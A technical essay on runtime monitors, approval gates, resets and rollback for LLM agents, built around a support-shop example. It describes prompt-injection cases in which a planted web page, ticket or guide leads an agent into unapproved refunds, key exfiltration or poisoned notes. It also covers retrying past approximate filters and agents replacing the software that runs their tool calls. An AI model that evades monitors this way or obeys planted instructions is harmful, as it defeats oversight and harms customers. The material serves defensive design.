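If the monitor reports a refund as accepted while holding it back, that report enters the agent's prompt, and the agent may falsely tell the customer that the money is on its way. The monitor can't retract that statement. An accurate result, such as "waiting for a written reason", avoids this problem. Better still, the shop can require the reason before the refund, which is a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce.

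### Events that the monitor can only observe

A deadline turns the complaint rule into a safety property, because once a complaint has waited longer than 24 hours, no later answer repairs the violation. A gate still can't enforce the rule because, as Schneider had already pointed out, a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time. A rule can therefore be a safety property without being enforceable.

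*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds to the theory of enforcement a distinction between controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, and events it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A 2013 journal version extends the work.

Take the rule "issue the refund within 24 hours of its approval", with one tick per hour:

1. A trace with the approval followed by 24 ticks still obeys the rule, so a transparent monitor has to accept it.
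2. The next event is another tick. The monitor can't prevent it.
3. The trace now has more than 24 hours without a refund and breaks the rule.

Blocking the agent at any point along the way doesn't help, since a blocked agent issues no refund.

Under the definition that Basin and colleagues give, a policy is enforceable only if every violation has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair and that ends in a controllable event. With the further requirement that a program can compute the verdicts, this is also sufficient. A developer can apply the test by asking which event completes the violation:

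| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can a gate prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| No outside e-mail after a read without approval | The agent's e-mail | Yes |
| No second refund to a customer within 24 hours | The agent's second refund | Yes, if the monitor can read a trusted clock |
| Refund within 24 hours of approval | A clock tick | No |
| No outsider has access to a record without a current approval | Possibly a person's withdrawal of approval | Not in that case, though it can cut off access afterwards |

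The second and third rows use the same clock and the same 24 hours. In the second row, time only determines when the gate may allow an action again.

A program can decide whether a policy is enforceable if a finite state machine can express the policy, although Basin and colleagues show that this can take a very large amount of computation in the worst case. No program can decide enforceability in general for policies written as context-free grammars, which are a richer class.

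The shop can make the refund deadline enforceable in two ways. It can count the agent's steps instead of hours, so that a monitor can halt the agent before step 51. This technically satisfies the rule, but the customer still doesn't have the refund. Or it can let the monitor issue the refund itself after 23 hours. The monitor would then do more than block actions, and this works only if it holds the payment credentials and the payment service is running.

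### Secrecy depends on the runs that didn't happen

Whether a message breaks the rule "The courier learns nothing about a customer's record" depends both on what the agent sends and on what it would have sent if the record had been different.

Suppose a record marks each customer as premium or regular, and the agent asks the courier for express or standard delivery. Here are two possible agents:

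| Runs the agent can produce | Does the request reveal the customer's status? |
|---|---|
| Premium and express, premium and standard, regular and express, regular and standard | No, since either request is possible for either customer |
| Premium and express, regular and standard | Yes |

If a test on single traces could define secrecy, all four of the first agent's runs would have to pass, because that agent keeps the secret. The second agent's two runs are among those four, so they would pass too, and the test would wrongly clear the second agent. No such test exists, because secrecy is a property of a set of traces. Schneider therefore concludes that a monitor of single runs can't enforce this kind of policy exactly.

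The example also shows that blocking can create a leak. If a monitor stopped the first agent's "premium and standard" and "regular and express" runs, that agent would be left with the same runs as the second agent, which leaks.

A monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter safety property that limits what can leak. Schneider's first example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The support agent's policy is the same rule with an exception for approved recipients, where a person makes the judgment instead of the monitor.

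A finer approximation tracks the data with labels, as *Tether* does for files. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next, but any word a language model writes may depend on anything in its prompt. Once the model has read labeled data, a cautious tracker therefore has to label everything the model writes afterward. A request for a delivery date then gets the same label as a copy of the record.

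The shop can recover some precision by having a second agent, whose prompt contains only the order number, write to the courier. That agent's messages would need no label. But if the first agent passes on only premium customers' orders, the courier can also learn from the absence of a message, which has no label.

### Shielding

Some violations become unavoidable before they happen. A car that is too close to a wall will hit it even if it brakes, so a check that only forbids touching the wall comes too late. A shield is a monitor that blocks any action after which a violation might be unavoidable.

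To find those actions, a program needs a model of the environment that lists how the world can respond in each situation. The computation works backwards:

1. Start with all situations in which the policy isn't yet broken.
2. Remove every situation in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could cause a violation or lead to a situation already removed.
3. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

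The shield then permits an action only if every response in the model leads to one of the remaining situations.

This can help with deadlines. Suppose the agent may promise a customer a refund by 17:00, and the shop's rule is to keep such promises. No gate can stop the clock tick that breaks a promise, but a gate can block the promise itself, because making it is an action of the agent. If the payment service always pays within two hours of accepting a refund, the shield can allow the promise if the service accepted the refund by 15:00 and block it otherwise. If the service accepted the refund at 15:30, for example, the money might not arrive until 17:30.

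The guarantee depends on the two-hour figure being right. On a day when the service needs three hours, the shield will allow promises that the shop then breaks. A support agent's environment also includes customers, strangers' websites and perhaps other agents, and nobody has a reliable model of how they respond. If the model allows for every possible response, the shield may block almost everything. Shielding probably suits narrow parts of the job whose behaviour the shop has measured.

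### A guarantee with four conditions

Ferrando proves a guarantee that needs no model of the environment, for a gate that only allows or blocks each action. Let $L$ be the set of permitted sequences of effects. It contains the empty sequence, and every beginning of a permitted sequence is also permitted. Let $u$ be the sequence of effects completed so far and $x$ the effect now waiting at the gate, so that $ux$ is the sequence that would result. The assumptions are these:

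1. Every effect passes through an installed gate.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks $x$ against the effects that have really taken place.
3. A mandatory gate that holds the action rejects every $x$ for which $ux$ isn't in $L$.
4. If the monitor rejects the action or fails, the action doesn't go out, and the software that applies the block does so faithfully.

Under these assumptions, the sequence of completed effects is always in $L$. The proof is by induction. The sequence starts empty, and the empty sequence is in $L$. Now suppose the current sequence $u$ is in $L$. If the gate blocks the next effect $x$, the completed sequence is still $u$. If $x$ goes out, $ux$ is in $L$ by assumptions 3 and 4. Either way, the sequence stays in $L$.

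Nothing in the proof refers to what the agent intends or why it makes a request. It holds equally for a careful agent, a confused one, and one that follows an attacker's instructions. The assumptions are about the software around the agent, and ordinary deployment decisions can break each of them:

| Assumption | How a support agent's deployment could break it |
|---|---|
| 1. Every effect passes a gate | The agent changes a mail setting so that the server forwards incoming messages to an outside address. The gate checks one change of settings, and the server then sends the messages without it. |
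| 2. One at a time | A customer has received 100 dollars today. The model requests two refunds of 250 in one message, and the software checks both against the total of 100. The customer ends up with 600, over the limit of 500. |
| 3. Every bad effect is rejected | The monitor treats all addresses at the company's domain as internal, but one of them is a mailing list with outside members. |
| 4. Failure blocks the action | The monitor times out on a busy day, and a developer has set the gate to allow calls without a verdict so that the queue keeps moving. |

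The second assumption can fail even if the agent makes one call at a time. Suppose a refund request times out, the monitor records no refund, and the payment service pays it an hour later. The monitor's total is now too low. The monitor should count a refund with an unknown outcome as paid until the payment ledger shows otherwise.

The theorem doesn't cover monitors that replace one action with another. If the monitor changes an e-mail's recipient, it has to check the new e-mail too. Ferrando also notes that a policy that depends on time must include time in its model of what is permitted, since a list of completed effects doesn't contain it.

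### When the program reads its own denials

The classical results assume that events have fixed meanings. Schneider warns that the rule against sending after a read works only if "send" covers every way the program can send data, including obscure ones. A developer can look for these in an ordinary program's code, which doesn't change during the run, but an agent with a shell can write new code that sends data in another way. Calls to the same tool can also differ in meaning, since an e-mail tool can be used to send a greeting in one message and a customer's address in the next.

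A second assumption is faithful instrumentation, meaning that the monitor's input matches what the program does. Schneider relies on complete mediation and on isolating the monitor from the program. Agents can threaten that isolation themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents replaced part of the software that ran their tool calls.

Another ideal of runtime verification, in the words of Bauer and colleagues, is that "the monitor does not alter the running system". An agent's monitor fails to meet this ideal as soon as it denies an action, because the denial goes into the prompt and the model uses it to choose its next action.

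The theory can largely accommodate this. Basin and colleagues describe a version in which a program that is denied one action goes on to another, for which it may need permission again. Schneider shows that letting a monitor choose between halting the program and notifying it leaves the set of enforceable policies unchanged. If the monitor always had to notify, it could enforce fewer policies, because some permit no further step. The induction above covers every sequence of requests, including those that an agent adapts to earlier denials, so repeated attempts are no more dangerous than the first if the rule is exact and the gate is complete.

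When the check is approximate, however, an agent may get past it by retrying. Suppose a filter looks for customer data in outgoing text and misses 5 percent of the messages that contain it. If the agent tries ten versions of a message, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that resends the same text gains nothing, while one that learns from each refusal what triggers the filter may do better than 40 percent.

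Retries also expose gaps in the monitor's coverage, because the agent looks for another route to the same goal. In the audit by Li and colleagues, one such route was the shell.

So the right response to a violation depends on how exact the check is. When the e-mail policy denies an unapproved recipient, the monitor can safely give the reason and let the agent continue, if the agent has no other way to send the message. When a text filter finds what looks like customer data, stopping the run at the first denial prevents the agent from trying again until something gets past the filter.

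## Blocking and pausing before an action takes effect

When a gate stops a call, the software around it can refuse the call and let the agent continue, hold it until a person decides, replace it with a different action, or end the run. The same options exist when the verdict is undecided, which for a gate means that the monitor can't yet tell whether to allow the pending call, perhaps because nobody has answered a request for approval. (The undecided verdict of Bauer and colleagues is about the run as a whole, and a gate normally lets actions through under it.)

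Refusing an action and letting the run continue is a sensible default for exact rules, since the model often finds a permitted way to finish, as it did in the tests of Agent-C and PCAS. Retries are risky when the check is approximate, so a developer can cap the number of denials in a run, as Claude Code does. Denials can also leak information. Chinaei points out that a refusal may reveal that a protected item exists, and the agent can pass that on in a later message that the monitor allows.

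A person should approve or reject an action when it is rare, hard to undo, and depends on something the monitor can't know, such as whether the shop owes a customer 400 dollars. Reviewing these actions takes staff time, and reviewers become less attentive as requests pile up.

Replacement works if the action has an obviously safe version. The gate could save an e-mail as a draft or mask a card number in outgoing text. Tallam describes returning the altered action to the agent as if it were the original. For a support agent, this carries the same risk as falsely reporting a held refund as accepted. Tallam also proposes "narrowing", in which the call goes ahead but the agent loses some permissions. After the support agent fetches a suspicious web page, the shop could remove the agent's refund tool for the rest of the session but let it keep answering questions.

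Ending the run is the safest response when the agent seems to be following an attacker's instructions, but it can leave work half done. For example, the payment service may have reserved money on a card but not yet collected it. The run also has to actually stop, and current agent frameworks often report that a run has stopped when it hasn't.

### Pauses and cancellations in six frameworks

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop functions of six open-source frameworks against four conditions:

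1. Between a pause for approval and the decision, no action under the gate's control takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer withdraw it, such as when an e-mail tool hands a message over for delivery.

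The tests use no language model, so there is no randomness and the results describe only the framework. Each test is a small workflow of ordinary functions, and only the stop function being tested varies. Instead of taking a real action, a function adds a line to a log, which shows whether the action came before or after the pause, rejection or cancellation. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation.

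Suppose the shop has attached a framework's approval function to refunds. The model returns two tool calls in one turn, a $400 refund and an e-mail telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework runs them in parallel.

| Time | Refund | E-mail |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.0 | Requests approval | Starts |
| 14:00:00.3 | Waits | Goes out |
| 14:00:00.4 | Framework reports that the run is paused | Finished |
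| 14:03:00.0 | Manager rejects it | Already in the customer's inbox |

The times are invented, but Khan measured the same order of events in all five frameworks that have an approval gate. The approval request suspends only its own branch. The parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a decision, so the manager couldn't stop it by deciding faster.

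The full results are these:

| Framework | Parallel action runs during the pause | Earlier action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
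| CrewAI | Has no such gate | Not tested | Yes | No, but see below |

CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five frameworks with a gate count as four independent designs.

The actions repeat because LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If a step pays a 40-dollar refund and then asks for permission to e-mail the courier, the customer gets a second 40 dollars when the manager approves the e-mail. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. The three frameworks without the problem save the results of completed work and reuse them.

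Cancellation fails mainly for tools that run on a separate worker thread, which keep running after the framework has reported the run as cancelled. Timeout behavior varies more between frameworks. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the late work has finished and taken effect, while OpenAI's kit rejects a timeout on any tool that it can't interrupt. Rejecting it is reasonable because the developer learns about the problem before anything runs.

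Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions run while the workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. So the shop can prevent the premature e-mail without extra software by making it a step that follows the approved refund.

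Moving to a more robust workflow engine solves only part of this. Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, prevented the repeated actions in Khan's tests, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout.

No framework formally promises the four conditions. Khan infers them from the functions' names and documentation, such as LangGraph's statement that its function pauses "graph execution". Khan calls the result a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves open whether it is a bug.

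### How often agents trigger the leak

The leak occurs only when a model requests several actions in one turn. Khan gave models from five families ten tasks, with 100 runs per task, and counted how often they requested a consequential action in the same turn as a harmless lookup. Among runs in which the model requested the consequential action, the rate was 14 percent for GPT-4o, 8 percent for Llama 3.3, 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate depended more on the task than on the model. On one clean-up task it was 75 percent for GPT-4o and 90 percent for Llama.

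In a live test, four models then worked on the three tasks that had triggered the pattern most, with LangGraph running their calls. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Every run in which the model produced the triggering pattern leaked, but Khan's workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If a developer attaches the approval to the consequential action, the calls that run beside it are lookups, which do little harm. The 215 runs therefore show that real models can trigger the fault in a workflow that contains it, but not how often deployed agents leak.

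Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools during ordinary customer-service episodes from τ-bench. Of these, 71 included a write, and none combined a write with a lookup. Claude never requested more than one write in a turn, but GPT-4o requested two or more in 9 of its 52 turns with a write. This is more dangerous than combining a write with a lookup, because one write may take effect while a person is still deciding whether to approve another.

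A model may request two actions in the same turn because the task calls for both. Khan wrote five tasks like this, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both actions together in all 500 runs. "Refund the customer and tell them" is a task of this kind. An attacker can also get a model to request a refund in the same turn as lookups. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o did so in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

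User reports provide weaker evidence. Khan found 13 public bug reports of related failures, including repeated actions and runs that ignored a cancellation. None describes a parallel action taking effect during the decision, though a user might well not notice if this happened.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every action has to pass. The code around each tool submits the number of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether it needs approval. SoundGate then works through these checks in order:

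1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released an action with this run number and key, refuse the new one as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

SoundGate lets a tool act only after a release. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but its late submission fails the first check. Wrapping the tools takes 22 lines of Python and requires no changes to the frameworks. Khan routed the same 1,200 live runs through SoundGate and observed no leaks.

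SoundGate holds individual actions and doesn't pause the whole run. In the refund example, if the shop marked only the refund as needing approval, SoundGate would still release the e-mail while the refund waits. To stop both actions, the shop has to mark both as needing approval, and the manager has to reject both.

A key such as "Refund for order 5512" stays the same when a framework repeats a step, so SoundGate catches the duplicate. However, it would also refuse a second, legitimate refund on that order in the same run. If the software generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't recognise duplicates at all.

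Even with good keys, the guarantee is "at most once", which is weaker than "exactly once". Suppose SoundGate releases a refund and the tool crashes before paying it. The retry looks like a duplicate, so SoundGate refuses it, and the customer gets nothing until someone checks the payment ledger.

Khan verified a mathematical model of SoundGate's core. One proof covers its logic when requests arrive one at a time. For interleaved requests, an exhaustive search of about 75 million states covered every possible order for four runs with three actions each and found no violation. A further proof extends this result to any number of runs and actions. The program itself has only been tested. Khan fed 12 million random operations to both the program and the model, and their answers never differed. A separate tool tried every legal ordering of two competing threads in three small scenarios. The work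 revealed two defects, including one that could release the same action twice. The proofs do not cover the network code, the operating system or the programming language's standard library.

On τ-bench, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and refused none of 20 legitimate writes. With a log that survives crashes, the median delay in a load test was roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time a person takes to decide.

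The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who designed the tests, built the repair and evaluated it. The framework tests are the easiest part for others to check because they don't need a model or a paid account. The repair depends on every action reaching SoundGate, which is Anderson's first requirement.

### Deferring the decision

SoundGate makes a held action wait, and usually the agent needs the result before it can go on. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, let the agent continue as if the action had happened and decide only when it is about to become irreversible. Their argument is that the evidence often arrives later. In their main example, a coding agent sets up a project by following an online guide:

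1. The guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many honest guides do this, so refusing would break ordinary work. But the instruction comes from an untrusted page, so Kairos defers the decision and writes the hook into a copy of the files that only the agent can see.
2. The agent carries on and saves a version, which runs the hook.
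3. The hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, and Kairos refuses.
4. With this evidence, a second decision-maker, called the oracle, discards the hook. The real project never contained it.

The oracle, which can be a person or a language model, decides only the cases that a written policy leaves open. The policy releases an action without consulting the oracle if the values that determine what the action does, such as a recipient or a command, match values from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. The policy can also forbid actions, and the oracle can't override that.

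Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and controls its file and network traffic. File changes go into a copy. Kairos holds any network request that would change something and gives the agent a stand-in reply. When the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a page, the oracle has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out. Kairos is what Ligatti and colleagues call an edit automaton, because it suppresses actions and may insert them later.

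| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, without → with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, without → with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0 → 2.7% | 82.7 → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks), GPT-4o | 37.8 → 1.7% | 53.3 → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo (attacker adapts to the defence), GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 → 8.8% | 66.7 → 65.3% |

A strict version that refused every action the policy couldn't approve stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks but completed only 42.7 percent of the harmless tasks. The policy therefore provides the security, and deferral and the oracle together let the agent complete more harmless tasks. Because the experiment removed deferral and the oracle at the same time, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from deferral. An oracle that judged each doubtful action immediately might do nearly as well.

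Because the benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, Hempel and colleagues connected the policy and the oracle through an adapter, and the scores do not measure the virtual machine's effect. They ran each configuration once. For the second and third benchmarks, the figures without a defence come from the benchmarks' own publications. The oracle increased token use in harmless runs by 17.7 percent. In separate tests, the file and network controls added about 1 to 2 milliseconds per operation.

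Continuing on stand-in replies reduces how many tasks the agent completes. In AgentDyn runs that contained an attack, the agent completed 37.1 percent of the user's tasks under Kairos, compared with 55.5 percent for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 percent of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. If the oracle refuses an action, Kairos discards the staged changes and notifies the agent, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's prompt.

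Deferral suits work that nobody sees until it is finished, such as code. It is much less suitable for a support agent in a live chat, because a stand-in reply to a refund request can become a promise to the customer within seconds.

### When the facts change after the check

A monitor's verdict can become wrong before the tool acts. Suppose a customer has received 300 dollars in refunds today and the agent requests another 150. The total would be 450, within the limit of 500, but the shop also requires a manager's approval, which takes ten minutes. In the meantime, a second agent refunds the same customer 100 dollars, so the approved refund now brings the total to 550.

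A system has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when something it checked can change before it acts. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this flaw in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something that a later call relied on, and someone could have changed it in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, lists only one other study of the problem in agents. That study found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

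Of the defences that Lilienthal and Hong tried, merging the check and the action into one tool worked best. In their Slack tasks it cut the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, mostly by removing the model's thinking time between the calls. Their automatic detector found only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. All their defences together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12 to 8 percent. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the share was only 12 percent without the defences, when the agent's plans contained a vulnerable sequence in 55 of 66 tasks.

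Even 0.07 seconds is enough for another program to change something. The shop can prevent this from affecting refunds if the payment service checks the total and pays in a single step, for example by accepting the instruction "pay 150 dollars only if today's total is still 300". If the service can't do this, the monitor has to reserve the 150 dollars when the request arrives and release the money if the manager says no.

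Waiting for human approval lengthens the gap from seconds to minutes or hours, so the monitor should evaluate the policy again just before it releases a held action. The e-mail policy also requires this second check, because a read during the wait cancels the approval.

The approval should also cover the exact content. If a manager approves "the e-mail with report.pdf attached", the agent can still overwrite the file before it is sent. The gate can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the message and attachment and sending that copy. An approval for "the refund on order 5512" leaves the amount open, but the gate can fix the amount by tying the approval to a key computed from all the arguments.

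### Deadlines and outages

Someone has to decide how long a held action may wait. Khan handles this outside SoundGate's core with a small timer program that sends an ordinary rejection when the time is up. In a test with a half-second limit, the rejection stood even when a valid approval arrived later. The support agent might give a manager ten minutes to decide during a live chat and until the next morning for an e-mail. If the time runs out, the agent tells the customer that their request is still open, and the agent has to submit a new request for the action if the shop wants to go ahead.

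In Tallam's approach, an expired deadline triggers a new decision, which is often to pass the case to a person. Either approach is safe as long as the lack of a response never counts as approval.

When the monitor doesn't answer, a gate can let calls through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). Failing open lets work continue during an outage, but it leaves every call unchecked whenever the monitor crashes, including when an attacker overloads it on purpose. Kairos and SoundGate both fail closed. Kairos treats an oracle reply it can't read as a refusal. When Khan killed SoundGate in the middle of a session, the next action failed. After a restart from its log, SoundGate still treated an earlier refund as already released. If the middle of the log is damaged, SoundGate won't start until someone repairs the log, because the record of a cancellation might have been lost.

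All four of the support agent's tools should fail closed when the monitor is down, not just refunds and e-mail, which are the obviously dangerous ones. The e-mail policy depends on the monitor recording every read, and a page request can leak customer data. The shop also needs staff who can answer customers by hand until the monitor is back.

Running more than one copy of the gate shortens such outages. Khan ran three copies that had to agree on each decision before the gate returned it. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and blocked a duplicate of an action the killed copy had already released. Khan demonstrated this once, on a single machine, and the proofs don't cover the code that keeps the copies in agreement.

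## Resetting the agent and undoing its actions

Blocking an action doesn't help with an agent that keeps repeating itself, or one that has already issued the wrong refund. In those cases somebody has to reset the agent, undo its actions, or both. People use "reset" for four different operations:

- Clearing the conversation empties the model's prompt, but the same program keeps running on the same machine.
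- Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to a saved earlier state.
- Replacing the process kills the running program and starts a new copy.
- Rolling back the environment reverses changes the agent made elsewhere, such as refunds.

Suppose the shop has also given the support agent a notes file for tips it can reuse in later sessions, and a way to schedule follow-up jobs. Here is what each operation leaves behind:

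| | Clear conversation | Restore checkpoint | Replace process | Roll back environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Gone | Earlier version returns | Gone, unless the new process resumes the session | Stays |
| Notes file | Stays | Earlier version returns, if the checkpoint covers files | Stays, unless the disk is new too | Stays, unless the rollback covers files |
| Sent e-mail | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays, though a correction can follow |
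| Issued credential | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid | Revoked, if anyone recorded it |
| Scheduled job | Still runs | Still runs, unless the checkpoint covers the scheduler | Still runs, if the scheduler is a separate program | Cancelled, if anyone recorded it |

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that requests a new credential and crashes before recording the credential's identifier. After the restore, the agent requests a second credential and manages that one instead. The first remains active, and nobody knows it exists.

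### A bad instruction in the notes

A restart can also bring back the problem it was meant to fix:

1. The support agent fetches a web page with planted text, which claims that reports of lost parcels must include the customer's full record and go to a certain claims address.
2. The agent saves this in its notes as a useful tip.
3. A customer reports a lost parcel. The agent tries to e-mail the record, and the gate denies the request three times.
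4. The monitor replaces the process. The new copy loads the notes into its prompt, as it does at every start, and makes the same request for the next lost parcel.

The gate still prevents the leak, but the agent can no longer handle lost parcels, and a tired employee may eventually approve the claims address. To remove the instruction, the shop has to restore the notes to a version from before the page fetch. It also has to check everything else the agent wrote after the fetch, including conversation summaries and the text of scheduled jobs. That check is much easier if the monitor's log lists every write after the fetch.

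### Checkpoints that restore only part of the state

Wu, Li and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and tested five. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own records, such as messages and completed steps. Hermes and Cline, two tool-using agents, save project files. E2B, a sandbox service, saves the files and memory of a whole virtual environment.

The team ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for mismatches that could change the task's outcome:

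| System | Internal state missing from the checkpoint | Restored parts come from different moments | Outside world has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% |

In an example of the middle column, a coding agent patches a file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If a restore then brings back the unpatched file but keeps the test record, the agent may submit the unpatched file. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately, so this combination can occur there.

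These percentages count potential problems, since the team called a mismatch security-relevant if it could make the task fail or change its result. But the team also built attacks from 30 of the findings, assuming the agent had loaded malicious instructions, and all 30 worked. E2B's zeros show that saving everything inside the sandbox together fixes the internal mismatches. It can't fix the mismatches in the last column, because payment services and mailboxes are outside the sandbox.

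### The monitor's state after a denial or a reset

The shop also has to decide what happens to the monitor's state after a blocked request. If the monitor stays in violation and the shop blocks on every violation, the agent can't do anything more, not even issue a 10-dollar refund. Ferrando contrasts this design with a gate that checks each pending request against what has actually happened.

In the seven-event run of the two-bit monitor, the gate allows the e-mail once a person has approved the recipient, while a permanently violated monitor would still deny it. Permanent denial makes sense if the shop intends to abandon the task after any violation. Otherwise the shop can run both, using the gate to allow or deny actions and the other monitor to record violations.

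Someone who finds an agent stuck behind denials may be tempted to restart the monitor along with the agent. Here is what that does to the two bits, R (record read) and A (approved since):

| Event | R | A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a record | Yes | No | |
| Agent requests outside e-mail | Yes | No | Deny |
| Agent resumes its saved session, monitor restarts empty | No | No | |
| Agent requests outside e-mail | No | No | Allow |

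The record is still in the agent's prompt, but R no longer shows it. Restoring the monitor from the same checkpoint as the agent isn't safe either. If a manager withdrew an approval after the checkpoint, the approval would come back, and the day's refund total would drop although the money is gone. Each part of the state therefore needs its own rule:

| Monitor's state | After a reset of the agent |
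|---|---|
| Record read | Stays "yes" unless the record is gone from everything the agent can reach, including its notes |
| Approved recipients | Cleared |
| Refunds today | Unchanged until the payment service confirms a reversal |
| Number of resets | Goes up by one |

If nobody is sure what the agent still has, setting R to "yes" and clearing the approvals is safe under the e-mail policy, though it may lead to an unnecessary approval request.

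### Signs that an agent is stuck

A monitor can use four signals to decide on a reset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers repeated calls, lack of progress and a limit on steps, for example 50 per task. To detect repetition, the monitor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's name and arguments. It raises an alarm if

$$\exists\, i < j \le t:\ \text{hash}(a_i) = \text{hash}(a_j)\ \text{and}\ j - i \le W,$$

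which means that two of the actions $a$ up to the present step $t$ are identical and at most $W$ steps apart. This formula already fires on the first repeat. The guide also gives a milder version that waits until the same call has appeared $k$ times.

A shop can set budgets for time, tokens and money as well as steps. The remaining signal is a missed heartbeat. A heartbeat is a short message that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A missed one may mean that the process has crashed, or that the network has failed while the agent carries on. The monitor should therefore cancel the old run at the gate before it starts a replacement, or two copies may serve the same customer.

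Each signal can mislead. Suppose a bank needs five minutes to confirm a refund, and the agent checks the status every 30 seconds. The calls are identical and nothing changes between them, so a rule that stops the agent at the third identical call fires after one minute, even though the agent is working correctly. The shop can exempt the status tool from the repetition rule and give it a ten-minute limit instead. Better still, ordinary software can wait for the bank and wake the agent when the answer arrives, which also saves model calls. The repetition rule can also miss a real loop, such as an agent repeatedly searching for the same thing in slightly different words. Each search has a new hash, so only a progress check or a budget catches the loop.

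Most frameworks already offer step limits, but *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers leave them out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. In one project, the code that calls the model looped for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and each round made the prompt longer. A limit on the agent's turns wouldn't count these rounds, because the agent framework treats the whole loop as a single model call.

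The team's program scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 loops without an effective limit. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is under 1 percent of the projects, but the true share may be higher because the review covered only loops the program had reported. A monitor at the gate would miss some of these loops, because a loop that only calls the model never reaches a tool. The shop needs a separate limit on model calls or spending, ideally at the model provider.

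### How often to restart

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has a well-tested way to handle repeated failures. An Erlang supervisor is a process that starts other processes and restarts them when they crash, up to a limit within a set period (by default, one restart in five seconds). If the failures exceed the limit, the supervisor stops all the processes under it and then itself, and the supervisor one level up has to handle the failure.

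Simple probability explains such a limit. Suppose a fault recurs with probability 0.7 on each try, and the tries are independent. Four tries all fail with probability $0.7^4 = 0.24$, so at least one succeeds 76 percent of the time. Once the first try has failed, at least one of three restarts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 percent. But if the cause remains after the reset, as the bad tip in the notes does, all four tries fail and more restarts don't help.

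Failures also reveal which kind of fault it is. Suppose half of all faults are of each kind. After four failures, the probability that the cause is a surviving one is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24} \approx 0.81.$$

A fifth try then succeeds only if the fault is of the other kind and doesn't recur, which has a probability of $0.19 \times 0.3$, or about 6 percent. At that point the shop should try a deeper reset, such as restoring the notes, or pass the case to a person.

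The monitor has to count restarts per case and store the count outside the agent, because otherwise a new process would start the count at zero. Biswas (2025), in *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents*, likewise logs every retry as a new invocation.

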